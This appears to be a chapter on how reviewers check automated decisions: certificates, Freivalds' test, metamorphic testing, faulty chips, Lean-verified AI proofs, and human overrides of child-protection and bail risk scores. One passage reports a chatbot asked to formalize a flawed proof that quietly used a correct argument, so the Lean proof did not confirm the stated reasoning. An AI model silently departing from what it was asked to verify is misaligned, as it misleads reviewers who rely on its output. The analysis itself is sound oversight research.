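The benefits office could get something close to a certificate for many refusals. If a claimant must meet eight conditions, failing one is enough to refuse her. The system could return the failed condition, such as an income limit of £900, with the document that decides it, such as a payslip for £1,400. The official would then only have to compare the two figures. A decision to grant the benefit takes longer to check because the official has to confirm all eight conditions. Either check is reliable only if the payslip is accurate and the limit is the one in the law.

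### Testing a large calculation with random numbers

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check matrix multiplication, a calculation that returns no certificate. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers. A benefits office might forecast its budget by multiplying a table of households in each district by a table of payment rates.

Each entry in the product AB comes from a row of A and a column of B. The first number in the row is multiplied by the first in the column, the second by the second, and the results are added. With a semicolon between rows, let

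A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8].

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose a program returns C = [19 22; 43 51], with 51 in place of 50.

Freivalds' test picks a column of random zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two are always equal. For r = (1, 1), Br is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), so A(Br) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). But Cr is (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94), which exposes the error. There are four possible choices of r:

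| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Exposes the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Exposes the error |

A random r never misses a wrong product more than half of the time, however large the tables. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i, which is

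(the part that depends on the other random numbers) + D<sub>ij</sub> · r<sub>j</sub>.

Switching r<sub>j</sub> from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D<sub>ij</sub>, whatever the other random numbers are, so the sum is nonzero for at least one of the two values. Both values are equally likely, so each test reveals the error with probability at least ½. If the office repeats the test k times with fresh random numbers, the probability of missing the error every time is at most 2<sup>−k</sup>, which is less than one in a thousand for 10 runs and less than one in a million for 20.

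The test saves more work as the tables get larger. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One run of the test takes at most three million, so 20 runs take at most 60 million.

The bound of 2<sup>−k</sup> holds for any wrong product, even one that a malicious supplier has designed to look right, as long as the supplier cannot predict r. The benefits system's 98% accuracy, by contrast, depends on the cases in the audit. The bound applies exactly to whole numbers. If a program rounds its results, the check must allow a tolerance, and an error smaller than the tolerance will pass.

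### Software without a right answer to compare

Most of the benefits system's work has neither a certificate nor a test as neat as Freivalds'. To test such software, an office would normally run it on cases and compare its outputs with the right answers. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle. The test oracle problem is that an oracle may not exist or may be impractical to use. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs with this problem "non-testable", and noted that people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

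The benefits office uses specialists who decide old files again as its oracle, but this is slow. It needs faster checks for faults like the one that adds an employer's corrected wage report to the original instead of replacing it. Suppose this fault roughly doubles the recorded wage in 60 claims a month, and 40 of those claims are wrongly refused as a result.

#### Changing a case and comparing the answers

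Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks how a system's output changes when its input changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. If one more dependent child should never lower a family's benefit, the office can copy a file, add a child and run both versions. An award that falls from £900 to £870 shows a fault, although £900 may also be wrong. If the system only approves or refuses claims, adding a child should never turn an approval into a refusal.

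The office could do this overnight with copies of all 10,000 files. It could also add a wage correction that repeats the original figure, which should change nothing. The faulty program would double the wage in every file tested this way, so the office would probably find the fault on the first night.

Someone who knows the law has to choose these comparisons, because a legal exception may make a surprising result correct. The test also misses any error that affects both versions equally. For example, a program that underpays every family by £50 would pass the test that adds a child.

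A comparison can be useful even when the program has followed its rule. If officials had moved Danielle Johnson's March payday from Saturday to Thursday in a copy of her file, her total benefit would have fallen, giving them a reason to examine the rule.

#### Bounds

A bound is a limit that a figure should not cross. Some bounds are absolute. For example, earnings cannot be negative, and an award cannot exceed the maximum for the household. The doubled wages would fall within these bounds, because plenty of people earn £1,600 a month.

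Checking earnings against a limit on monthly change works better here. Suppose 500 claims show earnings at least 80% higher than the month before, and these include 50 of the 60 claims with doubled wages. The fault then affects 10% of the flagged claims, compared with 0.6% of all claims. Most of the other 450 will come from people who started a job or received two wages in one period, so the office should treat a flag as a reason to check the payslip, not to refuse the claim.

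#### Control totals

A control total is a sum that should be the same before and after processing. Suppose employers' final reports for the month add up to £4,100,000, but the earnings the system counted add up to £4,148,000. The £48,000 difference shows that there is a fault, even though each of the 60 affected claims looks ordinary. It doesn't show which claims are affected, but the office can narrow them down by comparing totals for smaller groups. The difference will disappear when the office leaves out the claims with corrected reports.

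Errors that cancel out can pass this check. If the system credits one claimant's £800 wage to another, the total is still right, but both decisions may be wrong. Freivalds' test has the same weakness if r is always (1, 1). A product whose first row is 20 and 21 instead of 19 and 22 would pass, because both pairs add up to 41. Using r = (1, 0) would expose the error. Comparing totals for each claimant avoids the problem, if the office has both sets of records in that much detail.

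#### A hand-worked sample

An official can also work some cases from start to finish with a calculator. At 30 minutes each, 50 cases take 25 hours. If she picks them at random, she has only about a 26% chance of including any of the 60 doubled wages. She would do better to add cases that involve unusual parts of the rules, such as a corrected report, two paydays in one period or a child who turns 18 during the month. Five claims with corrected reports would be enough to find this fault.

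The reviewer should start from the payslips and the regulations, not from the earnings total on the screen. If she deliberately picked difficult cases, she cannot estimate the overall error rate from her sample, so the office still needs its random audit.

### Calculating the answer twice

An office could instead commission a second program and review the cases where the two disagree. Suppose each program is wrong in 200 of the 10,000 decisions and their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong in about 4 cases, and they would disagree in about 392. An official who reviewed only the disagreements would find that the original system was wrong in about half of them, compared with one in fifty of all its decisions.

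In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two American computer scientists, published an experiment that tested whether such errors are unrelated. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as often as expected by chance, and in two cases eight versions failed together.

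Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had not copied from each other made mistakes in the same places, including mistakes about the geometry. Critics objected that the students were inexperienced and that professional teams might share fewer errors. They might, but the experiment shows that an organisation cannot assume errors are unrelated just because the programmers worked apart.

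If half of the errors in the benefits example are shared, the two programs will agree on 100 wrong decisions and disagree in about 200 cases. The comparison is still useful, but it misses 25 times as many errors as first calculated. Better programming cannot remove the errors that both programs would make if an employer misreported a wage or the specification misstated a rule.

### Processors that miscalculate

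People who check a result by recalculating it usually assume that the computer does arithmetic correctly. In 1994 users discovered that some of Intel's Pentium processors sometimes divided incorrectly because a lookup table in the chip was incomplete. In one well-known example, the chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Multiplying the chip's answer, with all its decimals, by 3,145,727 exposes the error, because the product is 256 less than 4,195,835.

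Every Pentium with that design had the same flaw. Operators of large data centres have since found individual processors that miscalculate while others of the same model work properly. In 2021 engineers at Meta described a processor that returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which should be 156. The software used the result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and lost its contents without showing an error message.

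| Operator | Published | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2021 | A few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines |
| Alibaba | 2023 | 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, in a fleet of over a million |
| Meta | 2025 | About one fault per 1,000 devices |

These figures don't establish a trend. The operators counted different things, Meta's figure covers newer AI hardware, and all three could count only the faults their tests found. A faulty processor may get most calculations right and fail only on certain operations or at certain temperatures.

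At Alibaba's rate, an office with 20 servers would have less than a 1% chance of owning a faulty processor, so it should worry about its software first. A company with 100,000 processors could expect about 36 faulty ones. It can expose a faulty chip by running important calculations again on a different machine, even with the same program, whereas the same machine may only repeat the error. A certificate or Freivalds' test works whether the fault is in the chip or the program, as long as the check runs on a sound machine.

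### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians now face the reviewer's problem on a large scale. OpenAI gave an unreleased AI model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts the model had written, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Most were too long and specialised for anyone to check quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results also had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

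A proof in Lean is a chain of small steps. A short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) and earlier steps. The proof is in effect a very long certificate. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the author thought of it.

This kind of check would have been useful for the other results. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One of the three contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. The kernel would not have accepted a step that relied on the wrong sign. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*,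 but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

#### What the kernel guarantees

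If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem as the author wrote it in Lean follows from the axioms. A reader has to check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and work on the rest first. Quartz reports that the Lean proofs of ten earlier results, which OpenAI released in August, contained no "sorry". An author can also add an axiom, even the statement he was supposed to prove, but Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

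The kernel might itself have a bug, as earlier versions of Lean did. Programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely completely on this. But a kernel is small and has an exact specification, so its programmers have fewer chances to make the same mistake than programmers writing a benefits system.

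The same article describes the most extreme case so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody will read all 17 million lines, but mathematicians can read the statement of the hypothesis, which takes only a few lines, and the definitions it depends on.

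#### Why someone must read the statement

The kernel cannot confirm that the Lean statement means what its author claims. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) has no negative results, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that "a − b is never negative" is therefore true in Lean and easy to prove, but false in everyday arithmetic. A reader who saw only that the kernel had accepted it could be misled. Mistakes in definitions can be subtler. If an author accidentally defines a class of objects that contains nothing, he can prove any statement about all of its members.

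The written proof that accompanies a Lean proof needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. The original proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the successful check as support for the original argument would have been misled.

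Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof that OpenAI published in September for its most prominent result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control over four additional derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on), while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean proof cannot confirm the paper's reasoning, not that the paper is wrong.

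The result is probably correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or use one of its intermediate estimates. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had gained very little understanding from its 166 pages.

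Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing when translating it into Lean. A specialist can still read one theorem and decide whether it is the right one.

### A correct calculation of the wrong rule

For the benefits office, the equivalent of the theorem's statement is the specification, which describes what the program should calculate. A certificate, a second program or even a complete proof can show that an output matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the law. Robodebt's debts would have passed all of these checks, because the specification included averaging income.

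Suppose that 40 of the office's 200 monthly errors come from faulty code, 110 from missing or false information, and 50 from a specification that misstates the law. A perfect check of the calculation would find only the 40 coding errors. Officials need payslips and phone calls to employers to find the 110 errors caused by missing or false information. To find the other 50, a lawyer has to compare the specification with the legislation, or work through some cases from the legislation without having seen the specification.

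## Check a judgement that cannot be recalculated

A payslip can show that the benefits system used the wrong wage, and the regulations can show that it applied the wrong rule. No document shows whether a parent will neglect a child next year, or whether a defendant will commit another crime if a judge releases him. Systems that make such predictions usually return a probability or a score, and the outcome of a single case can't prove it wrong. If a model gives a child a 30% chance of entering care, the prediction is consistent with the child entering care or not. A diagnosis can be proved wrong, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, but the doctor may have to act before anyone finds out.

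A reviewer who cannot recalculate a score can still check whether the inputs are true, whether the case resembles those the developers used to build the system, whether the system's data leave out a relevant fact, and whether the output changes sensibly when she alters one input.

### Four tests on one phone call

Suppose a teacher calls a county's child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old boy who keeps arriving at school hungry. A call worker has to decide whether to send a social worker to the family. Her screen shows a risk score of 6 out of 20, which a model calculated from public records. A score that low suggests that the county needn't investigate.

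She starts with the inputs. The model counted no earlier calls about the family, but the county's case records show two that a database query missed. With those calls included, the score is 11. She should be especially suspicious of zeros, because a zero can mean either that nothing happened or that the software found nothing. She can't check hundreds of records for every family, so she should begin with the inputs that conflict with what the caller said and those that could change the score most.

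She then asks whether the model's developers had families like this one in their data. This family moved from another state five months ago, so its record may be short only because it has just arrived. The county can help by tracking outcomes for such groups. Suppose 5% of all children with a score of 11 later entered care, but 9 of the 60 recent arrivals with that score (15%) did. With so few cases, the underlying rate for recent arrivals could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%, but even 8% is well above 5%. The model's general accuracy is a weaker reason to believe a score when the case is unfamiliar, though the score isn't necessarily wrong.

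The worker next looks for anything relevant that the model has no data on. Its inputs don't include the teacher's phone call, in which she mentions that the boy's mother went into hospital last night and that he has been alone with his three-year-old sister since. The worker can confirm this by ringing the hospital. If it is true, the worker should send someone today, whatever the score is.

Finally, she can change one input in a copy of the file. Correcting the spelling of the street changes nothing, as it should. Adding a third earlier call unexpectedly lowers the score from 11 to 9. This may be a fault, or families with three calls in the old data may already have had a caseworker helping them. In a benefits calculation, the law determines which way an award should move, but here the worker has only her own expectations, so a surprising result is little more than a reason to question the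 developers. The test also shows only how the model responds. Deleting a father's drug conviction from the file may lower the score, but it doesn't change how safe the child is.

Reviewers may find this last test unnatural. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a survey in which judges saw how a defendant's bail risk score would have changed if the facts had been different. They were reluctant to use the information, although the researchers thought more training might have changed that. It is probably better to have a specialist run such tests on many files than to expect a worker to run them during a call.

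### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. The equation isn't bad, but its designers had no reason to include something as rare as a broken leg.

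Meehl was arguing partly with the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that statistics about groups don't settle anything about an individual. Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He may be right, but a caseworker needs some basis for her decision. The group's record is her best guide unless she knows something that sets this person apart, as the doctor does about the professor.

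Meehl also thought people find such exceptions far too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in a later article that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, quotes the passage.

Suppose that a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 90% of the time and that a caseworker overrides 100 of them. Ten involve a real broken leg, and the formula is wrong in all ten. The other 90 only look exceptional, so the formula is right in 81 of them and wrong in nine. The caseworker therefore corrects 19 errors and makes 81 new ones.

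Most apparent exceptions are weaker than the professor's fracture. A doctor can confirm a fracture, it almost rules out a trip to the cinema, and the equation did not include it. The two children alone at home are a similar case. If the teacher had said only that the mother was curt at the school gate, the worker would have had information that was missing from the model, but the same is true of many families who never come to harm.

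### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline staff a tool of this kind. Its developers had fitted two models to records of calls from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home, and the other the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the call worker the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

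The tool then began showing some wrong scores. Database queries were returning zeros instead of real counts, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still correct or close to it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what call workers did up to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score and those the county had to investigate anyway, which left 11,802 calls.

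The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also followed the tool less often when it was wrong:

| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
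| 11–15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Marked mandatory | All such calls | 66% |
| Marked mandatory | Should not have been mandatory | 57% |

Among calls that should have carried the mandatory mark, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low. What social workers found when they visited the families also supported these choices. Of the investigated calls that showed a score of 11–15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

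The call workers had information that the tool lacked. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the history that the tool had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that these workers had learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, and question whether staff hired later would do as well. The screen showed neither reasons nor inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

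The study doesn't show that anyone noticed a fault. A worker who gave some weight to both the score and the records would have made much the same decisions without suspecting that either was wrong. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. These scores clearly affected their decisions only at the top of the scale. Workers investigated 57% of the calls wrongly marked mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

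The "correct" score is only a prediction, and it may contain some hindsight. The researchers recalculated it later from records that staff had since updated, for example by naming a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, some calls would look underestimated because workers had investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such updates to matter much less than the false zeros. No one knows what social workers would have found in the families they never visited.

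### Judges who overrule the score

Much less favourable evidence comes from bail hearings, where American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation based on the defendant's age, criminal record and charges. They could overrule the recommendation, but by law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence.

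The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look like a worse predictor just for preferring to release more people. They also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, much as a bank has to estimate whether the borrowers it refused would have repaid. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone. The researchers could therefore use the defendants these lenient judges released to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

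They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

That last result follows from two figures. Among defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Suppose the judges released 850 people out of 1,000. About 135 of those 850 would miss court or be rearrested, compared with 147 of the full 1,000, which leaves only 12 among the 150 in jail. The judges would be jailing people about half as risky as those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the comparison with random choice is less certain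 than the comparison with the algorithm. The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm is also uncertain, and the true share could be close to zero or above 20%.

#### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges and were no more experienced. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges and the others differed little in how they treated the information that the algorithm already used.

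The judges differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted much. They were more likely to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict trouble. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been accused of a serious violent crime while on bail. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

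#### When the judge has another aim

Some overrides look like bad predictions but are made for reasons other than risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores for some offenders in the early 2000s. Judges responded to the scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

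Courts have long been lenient with young people because they regard them as less to blame. These overrides were errors by the standard of preventing crime, but many may have been correct by the ordinary standards of sentencing. Judges' discretion also worked against Black defendants. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where bail judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

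Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges' reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions. If so, researchers may have mistaken some of this leniency for poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison of judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so leniency towards the young can't explain most of the result.

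Judges may also follow a score to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

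### When an override helps

The Allegheny and bail findings conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured call workers against the score a working tool would have shown, whereas Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could beat a working tool. A person can easily be worse than a sound model and better than a broken one, and the call workers may well have been both.

In both places, overriding helped when the reviewer had information that was independent of the system and relevant to the outcome. The unbroken record of a family's history met both conditions. An out-of-state address was independent, since the bail algorithm didn't use it, but barely relevant. A long list of arrests is relevant, but the algorithm has already counted it, so a judge who gives it extra weight is probably counting it twice.

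This supports giving reviewers a narrow power to override rather than none. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests such a power for cases where errors in the data or unusual facts make a rule or algorithm unreliable. An office could ask reviewers to briefly record three things with each override: the fact they relied on, the evidence for it, and whether the system already had it. If specialists later found that overrides citing a false input were right in 170 of 200 cases, and those citing a general impression in 30 of 200, the office would know which kind to encourage. The office should also allow for reviewers who are applying a different legal aim, as the Virginia judges were, and ask them to say so.

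### The person the decision is about

A claimant often knows at once that an input is false. If an employer reports a £140 wage as £1,400, an official sees nothing odd, but the claimant will notice the mistake as soon as someone shows her the figure. If the official tells her only that her income is too high, she might assume that the limit is lower than she thought.

A useful notice would name her employer and state that the office refused her claim because the employer reported £1,400 for 3 February to 2 March, which is over the £900 limit. It would also state which document would correct the figure, where to send it and by when. When the decision rests on a prediction, the notice should list the inputs that mattered most, including anything the system failed to find. A man whose file contains the entry "no record of completed drug treatment" can send his certificate only if he knows the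 record is missing. Whether he has a legal right to such reasons is a separate question.

In practice, people often receive no notice of automated decisions and cannot meaningfully inspect or challenge them, according to work by the legal scholar Danielle Citron cited in Green (2022), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Agencies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer that gaming means winning an undeserved outcome, so using information to avoid an unjustified refusal isn't gaming. They also point out that disclosure can be partial. A fraud team could keep its scoring formula secret and still tell a claimant which wage it has on file.

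This kind of checking has limits. The claimant can't tell whether the model suits people like her. She may also dispute a fact that is true, so the office still needs documents. In child protection, notice before the visit could put a child in danger, so it may have to come afterwards.

Appeals catch only some of the errors that a good notice reveals. Suppose that 150 of the benefits office's 200 monthly errors are wrongful refusals. Of the 150 claimants affected, 120 read the letter, 80 recognise the mistake, 40 appeal in time and 30 win. Successful appeals then identify 30 of the 200 errors, or 15%, and none of the 50 wrongful grants. If a clearer letter helped 110 people recognise the mistake instead of 80, and they appealed and won at the same rates, successful appeals would rise to about 41. A manager who used appeals to measure accuracy would think the system had got worse, although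 it was making the same number of errors.

### Examining a few cases closely

When ground truth is missing, the nearest substitute is to spend far more time on a few cases than any reviewer could. The benefits office's audit can work from the file alone, but the file isn't enough to judge something like the risk of neglect. Two experienced social workers might each spend a day on a case, reading the full records and speaking to the child's teacher and the family doctor. Neither should see the model's score or the other's answer until both have written down their own.

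Suppose they do this for 40 randomly chosen calls and agree on 34, and the original decision differs from their answer in five of those, or 15%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 6% and 30%, so the exercise is better for finding causes than for measuring accuracy. If three of the five files contain a false zero, the county has found a fault that it can look for in thousands of other files.

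The social workers disagreed on six of the calls, so even specialists with a whole day agreed only 85% of the time. It therefore makes little sense to require a call worker or a model to match one specialist's answer 98% of the time. Agreement between specialists doesn't prove that their answer is right either, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

The sample has to include calls that nobody investigated, because Allegheny had no findings to compare for those. The county would learn most by sending social workers to randomly chosen families, but this would also frighten parents whom nobody had good reason to suspect. It could use only records and phone calls for most of these families, and visit only those where the records or calls raised concerns.

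## Decide whether the reviewer needs an explanation

Allegheny's call workers saw a score from 1 to 20 with no explanation. They still handled some of the wrong scores sensibly, because they could open the family's records themselves. Explaining each score might not have helped them do better. In most experiments, explanations have done little to help reviewers find errors, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people need to understand an output before relying on it.

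### Relying on something nobody understands

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London defended relying on a system without understanding how it works, mainly by comparison with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and lithium's effect on bipolar disorder is still not fully understood. They had good reason to use both because patients got better.

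A plausible explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a person can be justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives right results. Evidence that the process is reliable can include tests of the software, its record in use and expert knowledge of the methods behind it. They don't conclude that a doctor should always act on a reliable output, since a patient may have good reasons to refuse the treatment.

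The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet has the same ingredients as the tablets tested in the trial, but a developer may retrain a model every few months. A drug trial also measures whether patients do better, while a typical model validation measures only whether predictions match the records. A hospital could meet both objections with better evidence of reliability, without understanding the model.

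A more serious gap in the argument is that a reviewer who defers to a system because of its past performance cannot outperform it, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*. A good record may justify letting the benefits system decide some claims alone, but it gives the official nothing to check in the claims she reviews.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite side in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She thinks they often give up readability for no gain, because simple models can predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of arrests.

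One of her examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. If a clerk mistakenly types "4" for a defendant over 23 who has three earlier offences, the defendant can see that the error changed his prediction. With a secret formula, he might never learn that the number mattered.

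Rudin's argument is harder to apply to X-rays or recorded speech, where the inputs are millions of numbers that mean little individually. A readable rule can also be wrong for years. Robodebt's averaging was simple division, and the government kept using it after critics had explained the fault. Rudin could fairly reply that the critics found the fault because they could understand the method. That is a strong reason to let lawyers, auditors and claimants read a model, but it doesn't follow that an official with 58 seconds per file will catch more errors with the model on screen.

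### What an explanation lets a reviewer check

Suppose a learned model recommends refusing a benefit claim. The office could explain the recommendation in several ways:

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the official can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Earnings counted most towards refusal, then savings | Whether those inputs are true and may lawfully count | Whether the model gave them the right weight |
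| Similar cases | Five past claims like this one, all refused | Whether this claimant differs in a way that matters | Whether the office decided those five correctly |
| Smallest change | The model would approve the claim if earnings were £900 instead of £1,400 | Whether the recorded earnings and the limit are right | Whether another input is also wrong |
| Readable model | A page of rules or a points scale | Whether the rules give this answer for this claimant | Whether the rules follow the law |

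The smallest change that would alter the answer is often the most useful of these for an official, because it directs her to one figure she can compare with a payslip. But several small changes may each alter the answer, and the software has to select which to show.

A readable model is its own explanation. For other models, a separate program usually produces the explanation afterwards. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing winnings. Fok and Weld note that both methods only approximate the model's calculation.

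An approximate explanation can leave out the point that matters. Suppose a model refuses anyone with earnings above £900 or savings above £16,000, and a claimant exceeds both limits. Lowering only her earnings or only her savings would not change the answer, so a program that tested one input at a time would report that neither mattered, although each is enough to refuse her. LIME changes several inputs together and would detect that both matter, but its explanation is a weighted sum, which cannot fully express that either one is enough. Rudin adds that if an explanation matched the model in every case, the office could use the explanation and discard the model.

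What the reviewer wants to know determines whether an explanation must match how the system reached its answer. A line drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, even if the program found the exit by another method. Similarly, a certificate proves that an answer is correct, however the program found it. But an official who wants to know whether the model counted a claimant's nationality against her needs an account of what the model did. An approximate list of weights could wrongly reassure the official, as could the reasons a language model writes for its own answer.

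### A transparent model and an odd apartment

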